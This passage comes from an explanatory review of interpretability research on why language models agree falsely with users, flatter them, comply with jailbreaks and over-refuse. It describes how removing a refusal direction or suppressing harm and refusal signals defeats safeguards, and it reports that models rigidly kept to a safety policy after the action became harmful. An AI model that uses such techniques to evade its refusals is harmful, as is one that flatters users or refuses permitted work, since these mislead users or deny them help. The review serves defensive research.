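A threshold halfway between the groups would then misclassify about one case in 700. Real activations are not independent, so the actual gain is smaller, but the example shows how a probe can perfectly separate nearly identical states. In Gemma, two characters' activations in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

To rule out the effect of the character descriptions, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without them. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the scenarios for one mode involved an emotionally vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, those for another offered a chance of promotion or recognition, and those for the third involved someone hostile who threatened retaliation. The probe may therefore have learned to recognize vulnerability, opportunity and threat rather than the modes themselves.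 The researchers acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

Deleting the directions specific to a mode gave a much weaker result than probing. It changed the model's next-word predictions less than 7% as much as deleting the layer's whole output did. The researchers did not measure how the deletion affected the model's accuracy, or test whether steering could turn one mode into another. The modes also used largely the same attention heads. The experiment shows that Gemma represents different social situations differently, but it doesn't establish that sycophancy has three separable mechanisms.

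### Opinions and other claims in the prompt

Chen and colleagues offer stronger evidence of a mechanism, because changing a few attention heads changed the model's answer. But those heads may do more than process users' opinions. If they respond to anything in the prompt that points to an answer, false agreement comes from the model's ordinary use of context, which produces an error when the user is mistaken.

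The comparison with the base model suggests that the early heads respond to more than users' claims. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has no users, so the researchers inserted the statement "The answer is (B)" before the model answered. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in the base model and the assistant when both were given this wording. Pre-training had therefore already produced much of the mechanism, which responded even to a claim not attributed to anyone.

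Post-training more than doubled the influence of claims on the model's answers, through a route the base model already had. On a scale where 1 means that patching a head fully restores the original answer, the ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116 in the assistant and 0.051 in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers were almost unchanged, at 0.118 and 0.117, so post-training did not change how the model looks up answers.

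Itai Shapira, who led the mathematical analysis of how preference training amplifies sycophancy, later tested the broader explanation directly with Cheng and Orgad in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

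The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also became more likely to adopt a source's answer as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the professor. The models seem to weigh evidence but also to give users some extra deference, since an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a friend of the user.

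If false agreement and useful correction depend on the same process, models that resist one should also resist the other. The researchers tested this on a set of questions. The model had initially got half of them wrong, and for those the added claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. This does not show that Opus is the better model, because it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Telling models not to be sycophantic also made them less responsive to credible sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

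To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated how much setting a weight *w* to zero would raise the penalty ℓ for a sycophantic answer, using

predicted change = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

A large positive average means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers calculated this average over 512 examples of sycophancy, excluded weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

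Sycophancy fell substantially, including on new questions and new forms of pressure, while scores on tests of reading, factual knowledge and programming changed little. Removing random weights of similar size had little effect on general performance either. But the pruned models also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. The researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights.

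They then selected weights again, this time using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same, so the two behaviors overlap considerably but far from completely.

The shared mechanism accounts for only part of how the models use context. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt, but they were less ready to change an answer when someone made a claim about it. The heads that Chen and colleagues found may have the same function as the pruned weights, but the two experiments changed different parts of the models, and neither tested whether the pruned weights belong to those heads.

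The removal test therefore gives a mixed result for false agreement. Engineers can reduce false agreement without much harm to most abilities, so its mechanism looks separable if the benchmarks include only neutral questions. The mechanism is only partly separable if ordinary performance also includes accepting a correction from a textbook.

### Mechanisms that training selects

Even a fully separable mechanism would not make false agreement a malfunction. Suppose raters reward agreement with users to some extent, as in some of the preference data discussed earlier. A model that can work out the right answer would then score well by also identifying the answer the user wants and giving that one when the two conflict. To do this, the model needs some internal representation of the user's answer, and if it still computes the right answer, its internal state will be different when the two conflict.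 We should therefore expect a signal that separates false from sincere agreement in a model that has learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly conclude that sycophancy is "an induced policy, not just an echo bias". A policy here is a learned rule for choosing what to do. Their data can't show that preference training induced it, because they tested no base models. Chen and colleagues did include a base model, and found that the heads had more influence after post-training. We would expect this increase if training had rewarded agreement, but also if it had rewarded attention to what users say, which an assistant needs in order to follow instructions. Calling these heads a malfunction would require evidence that this behavior lost reward during training and persisted anyway, and none of these experiments provides it.

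It is also unclear whether models agree in order to please anyone. Shapira and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored only on factual correctness, and that either the user or only a private grader would see them. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

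This counts against the idea that the models agree because they expect the user's approval at that moment, but approval may still have played a part in training. People who learn to apologize constantly because others reward it may keep apologizing when they're alone, and a model could similarly apply a rule it learned from ratings when no rater is present.

### Reducing agreement without reducing flattery

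If the forms of sycophancy have different mechanisms, fixing one may leave the others unchanged. In the steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, changing false agreement had little effect on praise. They found the same in longer conversations in which users repeated false beliefs, but that test wasn't designed to elicit flattery, so there may have been little praise to change. Their main measure of praise was also artificial, since they had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classified the adjective it produced.

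Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also support overly positive feedback on a user's work or excessive approval of the user's personal choices. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often agreed more when they had earlier conversations with the user or a profile of them, but mirrored the user's political views more only if they could infer those views. A test that combines these behaviors into a single score may miss a fix that works on only one of them.

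Broader interventions can still reduce several forms of sycophancy at once. A direction calculated from a mixture of flattery and false agreement will overlap with the directions for both, which helps explain why earlier methods, including persona vectors, could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. But such a direction may also overlap with sincere agreement, so steering against it could make the model less likely to agree with users when they are right.

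In the replies that Genadi and colleagues print, steering only partly repaired Gemma's sycophancy. Gemma had correctly said that the *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to the *Stegosaurus*, and the user doubted it. Without steering, Gemma apologized and changed its answer. With steering, it gave the right answer again, but only after telling the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologizing for a mistake it had not made.

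## Jailbreaks and the gap between recognizing harm and refusing

Before language models became common, researchers were already arguing about whether image classifiers' mistakes were aberrations or default behavior. A classifier sorts pictures into categories such as dogs and planes, and a change too small for people to notice can make it label a dog as a plane. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Much of the early work treated these mistakes as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the vast number of possible images.

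Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that classifiers make these mistakes because they have learned patterns that work. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't see. Let *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for planes, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern appears in picture *x*. The pattern is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

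average of [lowest possible *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.2 in pictures of dogs and −0.2 in pictures of planes, and a tiny change to a picture can shift it by 0.5. An attacker can then move the average to −0.3 for dogs and 0.3 for planes, reversing which class the texture indicates. A network that relies on this texture does better on ordinary pictures but worse on altered ones.

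### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They chose a new category for each training picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. A person might see an ordinary dog labeled "plane". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

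With randomly chosen categories, the new network got 63.3% of the normal pictures right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of one category got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled planes. The visible shape of a dog then always pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes to still get 43.7% right.

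Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial alternative explanation. The alterations also left faint traces of features that people can see, and in one version of the experiment these could account for at least 23.5 of about 88 percentage points of accuracy. That still leaves most of the accuracy to explain. The explanation is also weaker for the version with consistent wrong labels, where the plainly visible features misled the network.

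The patterns would also explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks that learn from similar data should pick up the same faint textures. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabeled pictures.

On this evidence, the classifier has no faulty part, and training selected the patterns that make it fragile. Its answer counts as a failure because people judge which pictures look the same differently, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

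### Adversarial examples that carry nothing useful

In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled their target 99.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time.

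He then repeated the experiment with consistent wrong labels. A network trained on his pictures got only 2.5% of normal pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. It had instead learned to link the visible content to the wrong labels, which it gave 75.9% of the time. His alterations therefore contained almost nothing that helps to classify pictures and instead exploited quirks of a single network.

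Nakkiran also built a case where engineers can remove the cause of the fragility. The task was to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves it and withstands very large changes to the pictures. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny change could flip its answer on almost any picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

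Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful patterns, so fixing bugs would not make the problem go away. Both framings were right about some of the examples, but nobody could have told which by looking at the pictures or at the classifier's wrong answers. Jailbreaks could also come from a mix of bugs and useful patterns.

### Features that share neurons

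A later explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. A layer with 20 neurons has room for 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and activity in one feature leaks into the reading of another:

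reading of feature *j* = *a*ⱼ + sum over other features of (*a*ᵢ × overlap of *i* and *j*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i*. The leakage is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.05. If two of them are fully active, they add 0.1 to feature *j*'s reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a fifth of full strength adds 1.0, as much as feature *j* itself would add if fully active.

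Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, then showed that increasing superposition in such networks makes them more vulnerable, and that training them to withstand attacks reduces superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they found only indirect evidence that this training reduces superposition, and they could not change superposition directly to test its effect.

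In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features to predict attacks on small networks. The most effective alterations closely matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks that also fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

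Superposition is a mechanism for the fragility, but it is hard to separate from how the network normally works. A network can store more features when they overlap, and ordinary training leaves the overlap in place because it rarely causes errors on normal pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why robust training tends to lower accuracy, since reducing superposition also reduces capacity. To explain the relabeling experiment, they suggest that the invisible changes activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful on normal pictures.

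### Refusal as an addition to the base model

Base models answer harmful requests by default, so a jailbreak defeats a refusal behavior that developers deliberately trained into the assistant. By contrast, ordinary training does nothing to make an image classifier ignore tiny alterations to an image.

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Post-training rewards an assistant for both following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can bring the two into conflict. The other is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse.

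Competing objectives fit the view of failures as default behavior fairly well, because training rewarded both tendencies and a jailbreak only changes which one the model follows. Mismatched generalization is more like the railway chatbot's trouble with February 29, which came from a gap in the training examples rather than a faulty part.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism of refusal. They calculated a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Without intervention, the assistants they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions.

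This is a removal test in reverse, because removing the direction from the model caused the failure instead of stopping it. It shows that refusal has a separable mechanism, as declining for lack of knowledge does in Gemma. The models gave harmful answers once the direction was gone, but the test does not reveal a mechanism for those answers.

Later studies, cited in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), found several independent refusal directions rather than one, along with smaller features that also affect refusal. Other researchers found that some of these directions respond to particular framings of a request. Ablating one direction can evidently disable refusal even though the model represents refusal along several.

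### Separate directions for harm and refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could have represented either harmfulness or refusal, because the harmful requests they used were also the ones that models refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by reading activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it went on to answer grouped with the harmless ones.

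Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the start of the reply. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two had different functions. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

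The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the model answered affirmatively, whereas a general push toward refusing would have favored "No". The result for the refusal direction is less clear. A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply make the model produce words typical of refusals. If "No" is one of those words, the answer would have stayed the same whatever happened to the model's assessment of harm.

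The two signals can diverge in either direction. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low although the harmfulness signal remained high. Models also refused some harmless requests even though the activations resembled those for other harmless requests. "Recognizing" harm here means only that the activations resemble those that plainly harmful requests produce. It doesn't imply that the model considered the harm and decided to help anyway.

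The signal is useful even in this limited sense. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector, which they tested on a class of jailbreaks that often got past existing filters. Using Qwen2's activations, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

### Three ways to suppress the signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how successful jailbreaks change these signals, calculating both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, where a request could activate one without the other.

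The researchers compared three kinds of attack at layer 27, before the model had written anything. One kind suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both, so that the requests looked much like harmless ones. Under the second kind, the model complied even though the refusal signal was still active, so activity along the refusal direction in one layer is apparently not enough to make a model refuse.

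Chua and colleagues then read the activations while the model was writing its reply. For attacks that had suppressed only one signal, both were now about as strong as in other harmful replies. They were weaker for attacks that had suppressed both, but still distinguishable from the signals in harmless replies. The researchers conclude that a model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change course.

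That conclusion needs some caution. The researchers found the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so we should expect harmful text to activate it. They also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they were across the whole reply. Still, a developer could use such a signal to stop a reply partway through.

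### Where the harm signal fades

Chowdhury and colleagues traced the signal from the request to the start of the reply. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, and ran both requests with and without a jailbreak. Refusal rates in the four models they tested ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a jailbreak. On average, the jailbreaks cut them to between 0% and 10.4%.

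At each position, the researchers measured the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If **r** is this difference without the jailbreak and **d** is the difference with it, the strength of the remaining signal is

(**d** · **r**) / ‖**r**‖²

A score of 1 means that the signal is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains there. These are the ranges in the late layers of three models, for requests that each model had refused without the jailbreak:

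| | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak succeeded** | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| **Model still refused** | – | 0.26–0.30 |

When a jailbreak succeeded, most of the signal remained at the request, but little remained at the start of the reply. The signal there was also much weaker when the model still refused, so models seem able to refuse with about a quarter of the usual signal. For most of the models, the comparison also changed the standing instructions, which could have affected the result, but Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with its instructions unchanged.

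With the best settings, restoring the lost difference in the activations at the start of the reply made the models refuse every request on which the jailbreak had succeeded. Removing the difference when there was no jailbreak stopped them from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. The researchers chose these settings using the same requests, so the figures are probably too favorable.

They ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, using requests they had set aside. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with those from a run without one part of the jailbreak, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse replacement, which added that part's effect, raised compliance by only 20.5 points. These heads clearly influence refusal, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not find a complete path from the harm signal to the reply.

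Strengthening refusal in this way also makes models refuse harmless requests. Steering at the start of the reply raised refusals of harmful requests by up to 59.2 percentage points in Llama and 79.9 in Gemma, averaged over several settings. One such edit also raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and by 87.4 in Gemma, which would then refuse nearly everything.

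### Training recognition and refusal together

Chua and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, also called HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither. If *p* is the cosine between the model's activations and each direction, the penalty on a harmful request is

max(0, 0.5 − *p*(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*(refusal))

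A jailbreak that leaves the harm cosine at 0.6 and the refusal cosine at 0.1 thus incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the low refusal cosine. The same penalty applies while the model writes its reply. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The formula has no term linking the harm and refusal signals, but their directions became more alike in the trained layers.

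The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with RepBend, an earlier method that also changes internal representations. A language model graded replies to four kinds of jailbreak from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but it measures the average severity of the replies, not the share of attacks that worked. XSTest and CoCoNot are sets of requests that a model should not refuse.

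| | Harm score under attack | Refused on XSTest | Refused on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 80.5% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.257 | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| RepBend | 0.019 | 100% | 100% |
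| HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B**, original | 0.618 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| HARC | 0.064 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B**, original | 0.523 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| HARC | 0.148 | 3.5% | 14.8% |

RepBend shows that a low harm score means little by itself, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. HARC cut the harm scores of the two smaller models by more than three quarters with almost no increase in unnecessary refusals, and their average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same. Unnecessary refusals rose more in the larger models. Qwen 2.5 72B refused 14.8% of the CoCoNot requests after the training, more than five times as many as before.

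The researchers also added the method's parts one at a time, measuring harm on three of the four kinds of attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on refusals alone gave a harm score of 0.180 and a refusal rate of 23.9% on XSTest. Adding the term that preserves harmless answers cut the refusal rate to 6.5% but raised the harm score to 0.233. Adding the penalties on the two directions then lowered the harm score to 0.120 and the refusal rate to 3.5%. The preservation term therefore accounted for most of the drop in unnecessary refusals, while the penalties mainly helped against attacks.

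HARC did much less against attacks that suppress both signals, lowering the harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal, and the requests in these attacks produce hardly any. They suggest including such requests when calculating the directions. They did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works.

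### When a safeguard holds too firmly

Benchmarks of unnecessary refusals contain requests that are harmless from the start. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) studied a related problem that appears when new information changes which action is safe. For example, an AI agent is normally right to leave a running process alone, but not if that process is encrypting everyone's files. Choi and Kwon gave 12 models scenarios of this kind, first without the new information and then with it.

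On average, models that initially chose the right action stuck with it after it became harmful in 32.4% of the safety scenarios. They made the equivalent mistake in only 15.1% of everyday scenarios without a safety element. The difference was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43.8% and 15.5%) but tiny for Qwen3-32B (16.2% and 15.4%), so safety training doesn't inevitably cause it.

The models usually understood what had changed. In a sample of 121 written explanations, all but one of the models mentioned the new information every time, and 76% of the explanations rejected that kind of action whatever the circumstances. Unlike a jailbreak, in which a model departs from its safety policy, the harm here resulted from following the policy. A developer who makes refusal stronger without making it more selective risks more failures of this kind.

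### A broken safeguard and an older default

By the standard in Scott Logic's essay, anyone who calls a failure abnormal should be able to name the mechanism that normally prevents it and the condition that defeated it. Researchers can now name both for many jailbreaks. Post-training installed a refusal mechanism, the jailbreak weakens a signal that this mechanism uses, and restoring the signal restores refusal. The missing refusal therefore fits the aberration framing well.

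The term "aberration" fits the harmful answer less well than it fits the failure to refuse. Once a model no longer refuses, its harmful answer needs no special explanation. The model can answer with the abilities it uses for any other request, as it would have done before safety training. Answering is the base model's default, and it reappears when the safeguard fails.

Retraining experiments offer some support for this view. After retraining on about 160 harmful examples, a model trained with HARC was as vulnerable as it had been originally. Zhao and colleagues report that models retrained to accept harmful requests stopped refusing them but still represented them internally as harmful. However, harmful examples also teach compliance directly, so the speed of the change shows that refusal is easy to undo, but not that the old behavior was still present before retraining.

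Attacks that suppress both the harm signal and the refusal signal are a different case. If a request looks harmless to the model, nothing triggers a refusal. Mismatched generalization describes this failure better than a broken link between recognizing harm and refusing, and the likely remedy is broader training. The same distinction applied to false answers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's check was working but failed on Karpathy because his name looked familiar.

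Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested base models, so the origin of the harm signal is still unclear. Pre-training may have produced it, since internet text often discusses what is dangerous or illegal. Safety training would then only have had to connect the signal to refusing, much as post-training seems to have connected Gemma's signal for unfamiliar names to declining. If base models lack the signal, safety training must have taught models both to recognize harm and to refuse, and requests unlike its examples could trigger neither.

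## Hallucination neurons as a proposed common cause

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fabrication, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks all come from over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a user's request even at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. It reports that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons is enough to predict whether its answer is false, and that strengthening these neurons makes the model more compliant in several other ways. On this account, a model that invents a birthday is meeting the user's expectation of getting an answer.

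If the claim is right, three failures share one cause, and engineers can find and weaken it. Gao and colleagues also report that the neurons exist in base models, so the cause would be present by default. It would resemble the railway chatbot's apologies, which training had selected for but an engineer could still delete.

### Choosing a few dozen neurons

A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers. For each token, it computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the activations. Gao and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer:

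contribution of neuron *j* = ‖output of neuron *j*‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

The researchers asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

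Next they trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words of false replies from everything else, including the answer words of correct replies and the other words of both. This discouraged it from choosing neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar. The classifier gives each neuron a weight θ, and its training minimizes

prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

The second term penalizes the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, so researchers call the method sparse. Gao and colleagues named the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons are H-neurons.

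The researchers tested the classifiers on new answers, half of them false, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy with H-neurons and, in brackets, with the same number of random neurons.

| | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
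| **Gemma 3 4B** | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The H-neurons did better than random ones in every case except when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine with a made-up name. There, they did worse than guessing. This exception is awkward because an answer about an invented medicine is a clear case of fabrication. In Mistral 7B, the H-neurons scored 91.1% on these questions, but random neurons scored 80.9%, so most of the H-neurons' score did not depend on choosing the right neurons.

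### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the models ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. The researchers then measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, as in a question about a cat's feathers
- following a passage that contains made-up facts
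- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
- answering a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. It rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points between switching the neurons off and tripling them. The increases were not always steady. Gemma 3 4B became more sycophantic at first and then less so as α rose further.

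Compliance is more clearly a failure in some of these tests than in others. FaithEval, the benchmark of misleading passages, counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage, and Gao and colleagues used that score to measure over-compliance. As with Sherlock Holmes's address, following the passage is a failure only if general knowledge has priority.

None of the four tests measured how often a model gives a false answer to an ordinary factual question. The false-premise test comes closest, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is making something up. The neurons were chosen because they predict wrong answers to trivia questions, but the scaling experiment does not show that the neurons cause those answers.

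### The same neurons in base models

Gao and colleagues then applied the classifiers, without retraining them, to the corresponding base models. Post-training can shift the overall level of a neuron's activity, which makes a fixed cutoff between "true" and "false" unreliable. They therefore used AUROC, which needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score correct answers higher than false ones.

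Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a correct one. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding 10 to every score would not change the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

The classifiers did better than chance on all six base models, and scored above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. Post-training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Both results suggest that the predictive signal comes from pre-training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of fabrication as guessing.

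Neither result shows that the neurons produce compliance in a base model. A base model has no user to satisfy, so the neurons might track something simpler, such as uncertainty about the next word. Post-training might then have connected that signal to compliance.

### From trivia to law, medicine and code

A general tendency to over-comply should look similar inside a model whatever the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every classifier on every subject. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training but only 0.563 on the others. Across the five models, the drop ranged from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5.

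Some classifiers ranked answers backwards. In one model, for example, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

Their tasks make that conclusion too broad. The financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task was to judge whether an action is wrong, and the code task was to find security flaws. A model that misjudges sentiment has made a mistake, but it hasn't fabricated a fact. The backward rankings could also come from the form of the answers. If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on another, a classifier that learned to detect "yes" on the first will rank answers backward on the second. Some of the test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

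Transfer works better between factual tasks. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the neuron selection on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Their trivia classifier had an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions people had typed into a search engine. The biomedical classifier had lower AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets, but still did better than guessing. The signal therefore seems fairly general across factual questions, but the evidence that it extends to other kinds of error is weak.

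### Why sparse selection is partly arbitrary

Cavus and colleagues' classifiers transferred between sets of questions even though they relied on mostly different neurons. The classifiers for trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, and those for biomedicine and search questions shared none. This makes sense if many neurons carry the same information and the method picks only a few of them.

That happens because the penalty depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose two neurons are always equally active and their weights must add up to 4. The classifier can put 4 on one neuron and 0 on the other, or 2 on each. Both choices give the same predictions and the same penalty, since |4| + |0| = |2| + |2|. Real neurons are never perfectly matched, so chance differences in the training examples determine which one gets the weight. The other may get a weight of zero even though it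 is nearly as informative.

A penalty on squared weights instead spreads weight across correlated neurons, because putting a weight of 4 on one neuron gives a penalty of 4² = 16, while splitting it evenly between two gives 2² + 2² = 8. If a few neurons stood out, both penalties should give them large weights. But Cavus and colleagues found that at most a quarter of the neurons selected with the sparse penalty were also among the top neurons with the squared one.

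They also measured correlations directly and found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had passed over. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half of their variation, so a substitute near that threshold would be only partial. When the researchers resampled the training examples and selected again, the chosen neurons changed considerably. For trivia, two selections of ten neurons would typically have about six in common.

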